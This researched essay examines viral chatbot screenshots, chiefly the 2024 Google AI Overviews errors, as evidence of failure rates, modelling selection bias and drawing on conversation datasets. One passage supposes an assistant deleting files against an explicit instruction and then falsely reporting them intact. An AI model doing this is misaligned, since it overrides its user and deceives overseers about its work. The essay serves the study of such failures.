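# Viral screenshots and public outrage as evidence of how chatbots fail

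## What counts as a viral chatbot failure

A viral chatbot failure is a chatbot output that somebody presents as a failure and that many people outside the conversation see. "Chatbot" here means any product that answers questions in text using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to predict the next word. These failures spread mostly as screenshots, first on social media and then in the news, and much of what the public knows about chatbots going wrong comes from them. It is much less clear what they show about how often, and how badly, these products work against their own users. One episode from the spring of 2024 illustrates most of the difficulties in using them as evidence.

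### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

AI Overviews are short summaries that a version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes in reply to a search. Google puts them above the usual links. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced the feature's expansion in *Generative AI in Search* on 14 May 2024. She wrote that hundreds of millions of users would have access that week, and that Google expected to reach over a billion people by the end of the year (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Is Expanding A.I. Feature Availability in Search*).

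Within about a week users were posting screenshots of bad answers, and two of these became famous. Gruber (2024) recorded the searches behind both. One was "cheese not sticking to pizza". The overview recommended adding glue to the sauce, about an eighth of a cup, non-toxic. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a comment that a user of the discussion site Reddit had posted 11 years earlier, as a joke. (The $60 million is what Google was paying Reddit each year under a data-sharing agreement.)

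The other search was "how many rocks should i eat". According to the overview, geologists at UC Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock per day for the vitamins and minerals. The claim came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but the overview cited a copy on the website of ResFrac, which Google later described as a geological software provider. ResFrac had reposted the piece in 2021 because the photograph showed one of the firm's advisers, and there was little around it to mark it as a joke. Since May 2024, ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) has carried a cheerful note welcoming "our AI visitors".

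Google first defended itself by saying the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and unrepresentative of most people's experience, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024). Margaret Mitchell, a former AI ethics researcher at Google, thought this missed the point. In a post quoted in Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes* (2024), she wrote that the examples were not just "gotchas" and that people were pointing out foreseeable harms before someone, such as a child, died from one.

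A widely shared screenshot appeared to show a Google AI Overview telling a depressed user that one remedy was to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, with a Reddit user as the source. The article now headed The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) at first treated this answer as real. The newspaper issued a correction on 24 May, after a Google spokeswoman said that the result was fake and had never appeared. Four days later, The New Daily (2024) listed the bridge answer first among the advice that users had received. Android Authority's *AI Overviews fiasco* (2024) and Quartz both included it among the genuine answers, although the same articles reported Google's denial.

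Reid replied at length on 30 May in Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, which people have often misquoted.

She wrote that users had shared some odd and wrong overviews "along with a very large number of faked screenshots". She said the fakes included dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and that those overviews "never appeared". She gave no count or proportion, but The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported her as saying that most of the shared screenshots were fake, a stronger claim than she made.

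She also wrote that Google had seen nonsensical new searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". She said practically nobody had asked the question about rocks before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page addressed it, so the system had linked to one of the few pages that did. She attributed the glue answer to "sarcastic or troll-y" forum content, and conceded that the system had misread the language of a web page in a small number of other cases. She said overviews were about as accurate in Google's own tests as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a passage from a web page, but she did not publish the figures.

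Reid reported that Google had found a content policy violation in fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that brought up an overview. The post describes a violation as an overview with content that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so an ordinary factual mistake need not count. O'Brien (2024), in *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*, reported for the Associated Press that the overview calling Barack Obama a Muslim president did break the policies; Reid did not say whether the glue answer did. The figure covers only the violations that Google found, and nobody outside the company could check it. Because it counts unique queries, a search that a million people typed presumably counts the same as a search that one person typed.

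### Genuine, provoked and fabricated cases

Outsiders could check whether particular answers were real, and several did. In Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, Casey Newton confirmed that overviews were recommending eating one to three rocks a day. An Associated Press reporter whose story ran in The Independent asked about cats on the moon and was told that astronauts had met them there, played with them and cared for them. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* reports getting an overview that said dogs have played in the National Football League. Newton wrote that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, but that this seemed, for once, beside the point because the real answers had made almost anything plausible. He is right that the real answers made the fakes plausible, but anyone who wants to learn what the system did still needs to know which screenshots were real.

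It helps to sort viral cases by how the output came about. In a genuine case, the chatbot produced the output for someone who wanted an answer. In a provoked case, the chatbot also produced the output, but the user set out to get it by choosing the prompt or context, or by trying many times. A fabricated case is an image of an output that the chatbot never produced.

The bridge answer belongs with the fabrications, according to Google. Morris reproduced a clear example of provocation, a post in which a user recommended typing "1000km to" followed by any word as a surefire way to make Google's AI say something funny. The reporter who asked about cats on the moon was presumably provoking the AI too, though for a good reason.

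The glue answer should probably be treated as genuine, because people do ask why cheese slides off pizza. Newton made this argument in response to Google's point about uncommon queries. He granted that nobody at Google was likely to have tested a search about cooking spaghetti with gasoline, but said that questions about pizza or the religion of American presidents were ordinary searches that the older version had handled well. Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training* gives another clear example. Its author searched for "how to remember your password", and the first tip was to build the password from variations of his name and birthday.

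The answer about eating rocks is harder to classify. Reid's evidence shows that the question was rare, but a rare question may still be innocent. The first person to type it may have been a child, or somebody who knew the Onion article and wanted to see what would happen, and the screenshot would look the same in both cases.

Telling a real output from a fabricated one is also less simple than Reid suggested when she advised anyone who met a shocking screenshot to run the search themselves. Getting the same answer is good evidence that the screenshot is real. Failing to get it shows rather little. GZERO Media, citing The Verge, noted that Google was removing embarrassing answers by hand after users posted them. Overviews also became scarcer in general: in a later New York Times test, a copy of which sits in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI going wrong, only one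 of six queries still brought up an overview. And the system's answers vary from one attempt to the next. By the time Newton published, the rock answer he had confirmed was already gone. A careful reader who then followed Reid's advice would have found nothing, and might have filed a real failure among the fakes. (Fabrications of other chatbots' outputs raise the same trouble.)

### Errors, malfunctions, misuse and acting against the user

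The type of failure is a separate question from how the output came about. Public discussion tends to treat several types of failure as if they were the same.

An honest error is a wrong answer from a system that was doing its job. "Honest" here means only that nothing in the case points to deception. When asked which American presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Google's system produced an overview that listed Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, as a 2005 graduate. The university had published a list of alumni who shared names with presidents, and Morris explained that the system had missed the part of the page about shared names.

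In a malfunction, the system stops doing its job at all, such as when it returns gibberish or answers a different question. MediaPost's *A Word That 'Broke' Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers Reid's explanation of one such case, in which a single searched word "broke" the feature.

In cases of misuse, a person is responsible for the deception. A user who gets a chatbot to write a convincing scam message, for example, is using a working tool for a bad purpose. Someone can also manipulate a system to deceive the people who read its output. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man manipulated what Google's overviews displayed so that women would take him for a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of them.

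Acting against the user is the most serious and the narrowest of these charges against a chatbot. It means that the system deceives, manipulates or harms the user, or knowingly overrides the user's instructions, in a way that a mistake does not explain. Suppose a user tells an assistant not to delete any files, and the assistant registers the instruction, deletes them anyway and then reports that everything is still in place. Nothing in the AI Overviews episode looks like this, because a system that repeats a joke as advice has failed to recognise the joke.

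The distinction does not depend on how much damage a failure can do. Some users posted an overview on cleaning washing machines that put "chlorine bleach and white vinegar" in bold type, though smaller type below said to use one and then the other. Mixing the two can give off toxic gas, so this honest error could put somebody in hospital. The same objection applies to Reid's defence that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" (make things up), since they draw on web results. Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that false information retrieved from the web is still false, and that the result may be even worse because people had trusted Google's search for decades.

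A single screenshot is often not enough to identify the type of failure, because it shows the words on the screen but not what happened before they appeared. Determining whether the system had the right information and still gave the wrong answer usually requires the full conversation, and sometimes the system's internal records as well.

Embarrassment is not a guide to harm either. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who follows the industry closely, wrote in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that he had heard of language model providers talking internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. This is hearsay, but the category makes sense. The rock answer probably belongs in it, as few people will eat a rock because a search engine recommends it. The mushroom answer that O'Brien described does not, because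 it was dangerous and would have made a dull screenshot. The Associated Press had asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and showed the reply to Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University. She found it mostly correct but potentially fatal in what it left out. Its advice was to look for puffballs with solid white flesh, which many deadly lookalikes also have.

### Counting failures

The mushrooms and the rocks also illustrate selection bias, the distortion that arises when the chance of seeing a case depends on what the case is like. The Times described social media users competing to find the most outlandish answer. Their posts will be full of outlandish answers, whatever the system usually produces. They will include few subtle errors and almost no good answers, because somebody who asks about a coffee stain and gets sensible advice has no reason to post it.

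Screenshots don't show how common failures are because they lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. The denominator may count conversations, users or tasks, and dividing the number of failures by it gives the failure rate. Twenty bad overviews would be alarming out of a hundred searches and remarkably few out of a billion, but the screenshots would look the same in both cases.

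Even when the denominator is known, the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Google counted policy violations and reported a rate of under one in 7 million. Later audits found rates of roughly one in ten, which can be true alongside Google's figure because they counted unsupported or inaccurate statements in newer versions of the feature. WashU (2026) found that about 11% of checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted by the cited pages. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* describes a test, disputed by Google, in which the startup Oumi rated 91% of answers accurate.

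A single verified case can serve as an existence proof, showing that a behaviour can occur but not how often it does. Newton's check of the rock answer established that Google's system could present satire as dietary advice, and Google changed the system to limit satirical content. A provoked case can also serve as an existence proof, but only of what the system will do when somebody pushes it in that particular way. A fabricated screenshot is not evidence of how the system behaves, however many people have seen it.

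Before a chatbot failure can shape public opinion, someone has to notice, provoke or invent it and decide it is worth posting. Other users, the software that ranks their feeds, and eventually newsrooms then spread some of these posts and not others. Readers form a view of what chatbots are generally like from the few they remember.

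## Why a widely seen failure says little about its rate

How many failures of a given kind go viral depends on how much people use chatbots, how often the chatbots fail in that way, and how likely each failure is to spread. Multiplying the three gives the number to expect:

expected viral cases of kind k = N × p_k × v_k

N, the denominator, is the number of conversations in some period, such as a day, and p_k is the failure rate for kind k. The last term, v_k, is the chance of publicity, the probability that a failure of kind k reaches a wide audience once it has happened. The formula covers only outputs that a chatbot really produced, so fabricated screenshots add to the total.

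The chance of publicity, v_k, can be extremely small because it is itself the product of several chances. Suppose one user in 100 notices a certain kind of error, one in 10,000 of those who notice it posts it, and one such post in 100 spreads. Then v_k is 1 in 100 million. For a failure that shocks or amuses nearly everyone who encounters it, v_k might be 1 in 20. Somebody who sees only the viral cases can't work back to the separate terms of the multiplication.

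### How large N is

For the most popular chatbots, N is enormous. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's own records to count 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. N is smaller than that because a conversation can contain many messages. How much smaller is uncertain, but many conversations are very short. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and in 63% of them the user wrote only once. If the average conversation in June 2025 had between two and three user messages, ChatGPT alone had about a billion conversations a day.

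Newer totals are hard to find. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* gives a company figure of more than 3 billion messages a day, from when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, but that figure includes business plans. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down use by topic, country and age up to September 2026 but gives no total. The number of weekly users has since grown to more than 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the 2025 pace of roughly 26 messages per user per week, they would send about 4.4 billion messages a day. That pace may have changed too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, though a steady flow of new users would lower the average.

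Other companies' products add to this. Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, though monthly counts aren't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count. A billion conversations a day is therefore a reasonable round figure for N, and probably low for all chatbots together.

### The mix of failures in a feed

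To find what share of the viral cases belongs to kind k, divide the expected number for that kind by the expected number for all kinds. N appears in every term and cancels, which leaves:

share of kind k among viral cases = p_k v_k / Σ p_j v_j

The true share of kind k among all failures is p_k / Σ p_j, where the sum runs over every kind of failure. The shares in the feed match the true shares for every kind only if all kinds have the same chance of publicity. Otherwise the feed over-represents the kinds that spread easily, and a larger N adds more cases without making the mix more accurate.

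The numbers in the following table are invented, and N is set to 1 billion conversations a day. A dull error might be a wrong date in a summary. Dramatic hostility might be a chatbot telling a user that it hates them.

| Kind of failure | Failure rate | Failures a day | Chance of publicity | Expected viral cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull error | 5% | 50 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.5 |
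| Dramatic hostility | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 |

The feed contains ten dramatic failures for every dull one, although 500,000 dull failures occur for every dramatic one. A reader who took the feed for a fair sample would conclude that 91% of failures were dramatic, when the true figure is 0.0002%. The feed overstates the ratio of dramatic to dull failures by a factor of 5 million because a dramatic failure is 5 million times as likely to be publicized.

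Nobody has measured these quantities, but some evidence suggests the numbers for dull errors are not absurd. Potts and Sudhof used a language model to check their conversations for failures, and it flagged 63% of them. The failure was plainly visible in what the user wrote in only 12% of those. These figures come from old models, and Potts and Sudhof found considerably lower failure rates when newer ones answered a sample of the same queries, so 5% for today's dull errors is a guess, though not a wildly high one.

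In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected posts from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. After filtering out deleted posts, very short ones and those with hardly any comments, they counted a median of 107 posts a day. That is about one post for every 25 million messages, based on the message count for June 2025. Suppose that 5% of messages led to a dull error and, unrealistically, that every post on the forum was about one of them. Even then, only one dull error in 1.2 million would have been posted there, and most posts never spread beyond the forum. People also post in many other places, so this is only an order-of-magnitude check.

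The same distortion has already misled people about what chatbots are for. Chatterji and colleagues mention a 2025 ranking of uses that Zao-Sanders compiled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, which put therapy and companionship first. In their own random sample of ChatGPT conversations, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The sample left out minors, people who were not logged in and conversations that users had deleted, and some of those may be more intimate than average. It is hard to believe that they would lift 1.9% to first place. (A small share can still involve a great many people: 1.9% of 2.6 billion is about 50 million messages a day.)

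### What one case can tell

Suppose a chatbot's hostile outburst goes viral, and two people disagree about how often such outbursts happen. One thinks the rate is 1 in 10 million conversations, and the other thinks it is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. The viral case can help settle the disagreement only if such a case was more likely at one rate than at the other.

If failures occur independently, the number of viral cases in a day follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of at least one viral case is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of viral cases. At the lower rate, there are 100 outbursts a day. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of going viral, λ is 5 and the chance of at least one viral case is 99.3%. At the higher rate, there are 10,000 outbursts a day, λ is 500, and the chance is practically 100%.

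Dividing the second chance by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither, and here the ratio is 1.007. A person who first thought the two rates equally probable should now give the higher one a probability of 50.2%. Seeing the screenshot should therefore barely change their view of how often the chatbot turns on people, even though one rate is a hundred times the other.

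A single viral case is still evidence against very low rates. If outbursts happened in only 1 conversation in 10 billion, the chance of a viral one on any given day would be about 0.5%, so seeing one would favour the rate of 1 in 10 million over this lower rate by about 200 to 1. A single case can therefore refute a company's claim that its product practically never has such outbursts.

Even this depends on how long people have been watching. Over a year, the chance of at least one viral case at a rate of 1 in 10 billion rises to 84%, and the ratio falls from about 200 to about 1.2. Most people who bring up a famous screenshot are recalling something from the past few years. Over that long, with billions of conversations, even an extremely rare failure will probably happen to someone who posts it.

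Companies and their critics can therefore both be right about the facts. By Google's figure of fewer than one policy violation in 7 million unique queries, a billion such queries could still produce more than 140 violations, enough for weeks of social media posts.

### When a count would be informative

Under the right conditions, counting viral cases is better evidence of a failure rate than pointing to a single case. The two rates above imply 5 and 500 viral outbursts a day, so a careful observer who counted 5 could dismiss the higher rate. The observer would estimate the failure rate by dividing the count by N × v_k.

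That calculation requires knowing v_k, and outsiders generally don't. Five cases a day could result from a failure rate of 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 20 chance of publicity, or equally well from a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of publicity. An observer can't distinguish these explanations from the count alone, even by counting for longer, because the count depends only on the product of the two numbers.

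Even if v_k were unknown, a doubling of the count (with N unchanged) would show that the failure rate had doubled, as long as v_k was constant. But v_k seems to drift. Dai and colleagues treat posts on r/ChatGPT as reflecting what users find worth posting about at the time. They say that nobody can quantify this without real usage data, but they show that it changes. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Dai and colleagues attribute this to users' rising expectations, in which case complaints could have increased without the product getting any worse. Comparisons over time are therefore risky, but they can still be useful.

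Attention is also limited. If readers and editors have room for 10 stories a day about hostile chatbots, all 5 expected cases are covered at the lower failure rate, but only 10 of a potential 500 are covered at the higher rate. A hundredfold increase in failures therefore only doubles the count. Once attention is saturated, v_k falls as failures become more common, and the count stops rising.

The cases also have to be independent. Twenty posts about one conversation are one case, and a user who repeats the same trick all afternoon can produce a whole series of cases that aren't independent. A count of separate incidents would be useful if it were gathered while v_k was known and steady and people still had attention to spare, but a count of angry posts during a bad week for a company meets none of these conditions.

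### How bad the typical failure is

Viral cases can also mislead people about severity. If more harmful failures tend to spread more easily, viral failures are more harmful on average than failures as a whole. Suppose failures of kind k occur at rate p_k, go viral with probability v_k, and do harm h_k. The average harm is Σ p_k h_k / Σ p_k among all failures and Σ p_k v_k h_k / Σ p_k v_k among viral ones. The second average exceeds the first by the covariance of h_k and v_k across all failures, divided by the average v_k.

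In the invented example, if a dull error does 1 unit of harm and a hostile outburst does 100, the average harm is barely above 1 among all failures but 91 among viral ones. The feed also gives a poor idea of the total harm, because the dull errors add up to 50 million units a day and the outbursts to 10,000. Whether many small annoyances can outweigh a few frightening conversations is a moral question, and reasonable people will refuse to add them up like this. Considering that question properly still requires looking at the dull errors as well as the outbursts.

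The overstatement depends on more harmful failures getting more publicity, and often they don't. A third invented kind of failure is dangerous advice that looks sensible, such as the mushroom answer that the Associated Press obtained. In this example, it occurs in 1 conversation in a million, does 10,000 units of harm each time, and has the same 1 in 100 million chance of publicity as the dull error. It would happen 1,000 times a day and do a thousand times as much total harm as the outbursts, but it would go viral only about once every 270 years. Readers of this feed would think the typical failure is far worse than it is and never hear of the worst kind.

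### When nothing goes viral

The absence of viral cases should therefore reassure us very little. In the dangerous-advice example, the chance of a year without a viral case is 99.6%, compared with 100% if the chatbot never gave such advice. The likelihood ratio is again close to 1, so a year without a viral case barely helps distinguish a safe chatbot from one that gives dangerous advice 365,000 times a year.

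If three viral cases were expected in a year, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so a year with no viral cases makes it implausible that many more than three were expected. Three expected viral cases correspond to 3 / v_k actual failures, where v_k is the chance of publicity. For hostile outbursts, with a 1 in 20 chance of publicity, that is 60 failures, so a quiet year would be excellent evidence that outbursts were very rare. For a kind of failure with a 1 in 100 million chance, it is 300 million failures, so a quiet year would be compatible with one such failure in every 1,200 conversations.

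A lack of public complaints is thus good evidence only about failures that users would easily notice, such as insults. This is a problem for anyone who worries about chatbots acting against their users, because a user whom a chatbot has successfully deceived does not know that there is anything to post.

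## Which failures users notice and share

Users don't post failures they never notice, whether the chatbot deceived them or they mistook an ordinary error for a good answer. The best evidence on how often users notice comes from Potts and Sudhof, who looked at whether users reacted to the failures in a set of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations.

### How often users react

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million exchanges with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the 478,498 English conversations and removed any that ended in an immediate refusal or that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. They drew their 100,000 at random from the rest. The adversarial conversations were mostly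 attempts to get around ChatGPT's rules, so the sample contains few of the provoked failures that spread widely on social media.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, marked 62,557 conversations in the sample as failures. In 7,632 of these (12%), the failures were visible, meaning that the user noticed the problem and reacted, for instance by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request. Another 49,368 (79%) had invisible failures, to which the user did not overtly react in the conversation. The remaining 5,557 (9%) had both kinds.

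The 79% figure probably overstates how much users miss, because most of the sampled conversations contain only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. Among the longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure may be too low, because a bad first answer is one reason people write a second message.

A user who says nothing to the chatbot may still have noticed the failure. Some users may see that an answer is useless and close the window, while others may post a screenshot of it without replying. Opus would have had to class both failures as invisible. The most common type of invisible failure, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", is a conversation that stops before the user's problem is solved. They warn in their definition that it is the hardest type to identify, since the only evidence for it is the user's silence.

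### How far to trust the labels

The failure rate of 63% is so high partly because the definition of failure is broad, covering any output that is wrong, off-target or inadequate. The labelling models looked for problems such as answering without asking a clarifying question and giving more than the user requested. Many users wouldn't call either of these a failure.

To label the conversations, Opus and two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, first checked each one for 63 signals, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Opus then read a short report of those signals, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed. GPT-5.4 made the same decisions for a sample of 10,000 conversations and agreed with Opus on 94% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was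 0.84. It was only 0.62 when both models worked from the conversations alone.

Potts and Sudhof preferred the method with the higher agreement. But two models given the same summary will tend to agree even if it is wrong, and Potts and Sudhof don't report how often the labels matched human judgement. The models agreed less about the signals themselves. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot, 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error, and 0.20 for whether it had made an assumption without saying so. The count of user reactions is therefore more trustworthy than the count of chatbot failures.

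False alarms would nearly all be counted as invisible failures, because users don't object to errors that aren't there. If half of the 49,368 invisible failures were false alarms, the invisible share of all failures would fall from 79% to 65%, which is still a majority.

Both authors work at the company Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford. They recommend their categories to firms that monitor AI products, and anyone selling such monitoring would benefit if there were many hidden failures. That is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the results, and they have published their code and data for others to check.

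To test newer models, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the user messages from 2,000 conversations that each contained only one. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. Opus graded the answers, including its own, but a drop that large is probably real.

They add that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This finding means very little, because the WildChat users never saw the new answers and could not react to them. The changes in particular signals are more informative. Stalled conversations fell from 167 with the original answers to 8 with Sonnet's, and answers that drifted off topic fell from 74 to none, but silent assumptions fell only from 316 to 199. Perhaps obvious flaws are disappearing faster than subtle ones, in which case users would now notice a smaller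 share of what goes wrong. But the evidence is mixed, because malfunctions, which ought to be easy to spot, rose from 30 to 69, and the models' labels for silent assumptions hardly agreed.

### The failures that stay hidden

Some failures are almost certain to drop out at this stage. In what Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete assurance and the user accepts it. In "the silent mismatch", it gives a competent answer to a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind. Each of these turned up in more conversations than all the visible failures put together. (It is no discovery that users fail to notice a confidence trap, since the user's acceptance is part of the definition. What the labels add is an estimate of how common it is.)

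In "the drift", a conversation moves away from what the user originally wanted, either abruptly or over many messages. When this happens slowly, each reply may look reasonable beside the one before it, so a user who later notices the problem will have trouble finding one reply that shows where the conversation went wrong.

Whether users notice also depends on the subject. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where many users are experts and an error is obvious when a program doesn't run. Silent mismatches clustered in creative writing. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying about the subjects in which users rarely complain, which seems right. A lack of complaints about code is mildly reassuring, but people who ask for medical or legal explanations could be failing to complain only because they can't judge the answers.

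Chatbots often appeal to authority without linking to a source, which makes their claims harder to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. They detected an appeal to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the chatbot's answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. Correcting for the detector's false positives lowers the first figure to about 21%, and the stored conversations may lack sources that users saw on the screen.

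An error that the user misses can still become public if somebody else catches it. Biswas and Lin recall *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court punished lawyers in 2023 for citing judicial decisions that an AI system had made up. Few chatbot conversations produce output that a judge later reads.

Failing to notice errors nonetheless removes a much smaller share of them from public view than failing to post about them. Suppose users notice half of all errors, as the longer WildChat conversations suggest. On the earlier assumptions of a 5% error rate and a forum in which every post is about a dull error, r/ChatGPT would still receive only one post for every 600,000 noticed errors. Users' failure to notice errors affects which kinds of failure reach the public more than it explains why so few do.

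### What people chose to screenshot

Screenshots from ChatGPT's first months give a rough idea of how people choose what to post. In *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) gathered tweets about AI tools in 14 languages up to 2 May 2023. They used rules to identify ChatGPT screenshots among the images and text-recognition software to read them, yielding 507,714 interactions. They also developed categories for what users were doing, and later applied a classifier with those categories to WildChat.

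The table compares the two sources. The first column covers the 6,553 screenshots behind the categories, and the Russian columns allow a comparison within one language. "Preference" means asking the chatbot for a subjective or personalized answer.

| Use | Twitter, categorized set | WildChat, English | Twitter, Russian | WildChat, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 35.6% | 29.1% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
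| Preference | 26.4% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| Business or creative tasks | 22.0% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 30.6% |
| Dialogue | 6.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Humour, wit and riddles | 4.9% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Other | 4.9% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

(For Russian Twitter, the percentages that Murayama and colleagues print for dialogue and humour, 4.3% and 6.1%, don't fit their own counts. The table uses the counts.)

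Business and creative tasks make up half of the English conversations in WildChat but only 22% of the categorized screenshots from Twitter. Humour's share is more than five times as large in the screenshots as in WildChat. This comparison is loose because the screenshots come from a collection in 14 languages. In the Russian data, the large gap in preference questions disappears, but the gap in humour remains. If WildChat fairly represents how Russian speakers used ChatGPT, a humorous exchange was about seven times as likely to end up in a tweeted screenshot as help with a task.

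These figures describe how people used ChatGPT, whether or not it failed, so a screenshot of a riddle may well show the chatbot solving it. They also date from when ChatGPT was new and almost any reply might have seemed worth showing to friends. They do support the conclusion that people's choice of what to post was already far from random before any feed had ranked the posts. Some ordinary uses do get posted, though, such as search, which made up nearly the same share of Russian screenshots as of Russian conversations.

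### What people share by link

Users can also share a conversation through a share link, which is a web address the chatbot service creates to display the stored conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public this way between April 2023 and October 2025. They found the links through the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. About 72% of the conversations are with ChatGPT, and the rest are with Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

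Yan and colleagues warn that people who share conversations probably pick the ones they consider appropriate or valuable. The shared conversations in ShareChat fit that description. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of their user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. ShareChat conversations also averaged 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat, and the chatbots' answers were about twice as long.

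Most of the shared conversations also seem to have gone well. Yan and colleagues had a language model list what each user wanted and judge whether the chatbot had provided it. The proportion of goals fully met ranged from 67% for Perplexity to 88% for Claude, with ChatGPT at 83%. A collection of share links is therefore very different from a collection of complaints. But there is no matching figure for unshared conversations, so it is unclear whether users prefer to share successes.

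WildChat has its own bias, since its users knew their conversations would be published and may have behaved differently. Yan and colleagues say neither dataset should count as the truth about ordinary use, and recommend using them together.

Biswas and Lin had a language model classify each user's reply by whether the user accepted the chatbot's answer, checked it (by asking for a source, for example) or challenged it. Users checked or challenged 30.3% of the answers in ShareChat and 25.2% of those in WildChat.

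The difference between ShareChat and WildChat is too small to show that people tend to share conversations in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake, because the two samples also differ in other ways. Biswas and Lin used four chatbot products from ShareChat but only ChatGPT from WildChat, and they restricted only WildChat to users in the United States. A user's challenge also doesn't show that the answer was wrong, since people ask "are you sure?" about correct answers and accept false ones. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the sampled replies that the model had labelled as checks or challenges, but nobody measured how many the model had missed.

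Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, they questioned more than 70% of the answers, compared with 28.7% overall. This group included about 14% of the technical-help conversations but only 5.2% of the writing conversations. If screenshots of failures come mainly from users who are already arguing with the chatbot, they will over-represent technical subjects regardless of how often chatbots fail at them.

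### Why people post, and what holds them back

There is little direct evidence about why users share chatbot failures. Dai and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into social media, suggest that novelty and strong emotion often drive people to post. This is consistent with their record of r/ChatGPT, where posts about particular applications, such as programming and role-playing games, became less common over three years. They think these uses may have become too routine to mention, although some of the discussion may have moved to specialized forums. Users should likewise become less likely to post about a failure as it becomes routine.

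Strong emotion can lead users to post far more than usual. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum received about 700 posts a day instead of its usual 125. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about the change, including the removal of GPT-4o, an older model some users had grown attached to. At least 30.5% of these posts involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, such as companionship or mental health support, though such engagement makes up under 2% of use.

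That gap could be called selection bias, but Dai and colleagues read it as a sign of how much the change mattered to those users. Both can be correct. Someone who has lost a source of comfort has more reason to complain than someone whose spreadsheet formulas got slightly worse, so the posts make the problem look more common than it was but give a fair idea of how bad it felt. The people complaining were also unrepresentative, since Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

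The same forum gives reason to doubt that intimate subjects keep people from posting. About 3.5% of its posts concerned therapy or companionship, more than the share of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection. Reddit users can write under invented names and describe a conversation without showing it. They still care about privacy, since posts about therapy were more than twice as likely as the average post to mention it. Intimate failures may therefore reach the public more often as written accounts than as screenshots, which makes them harder to verify.

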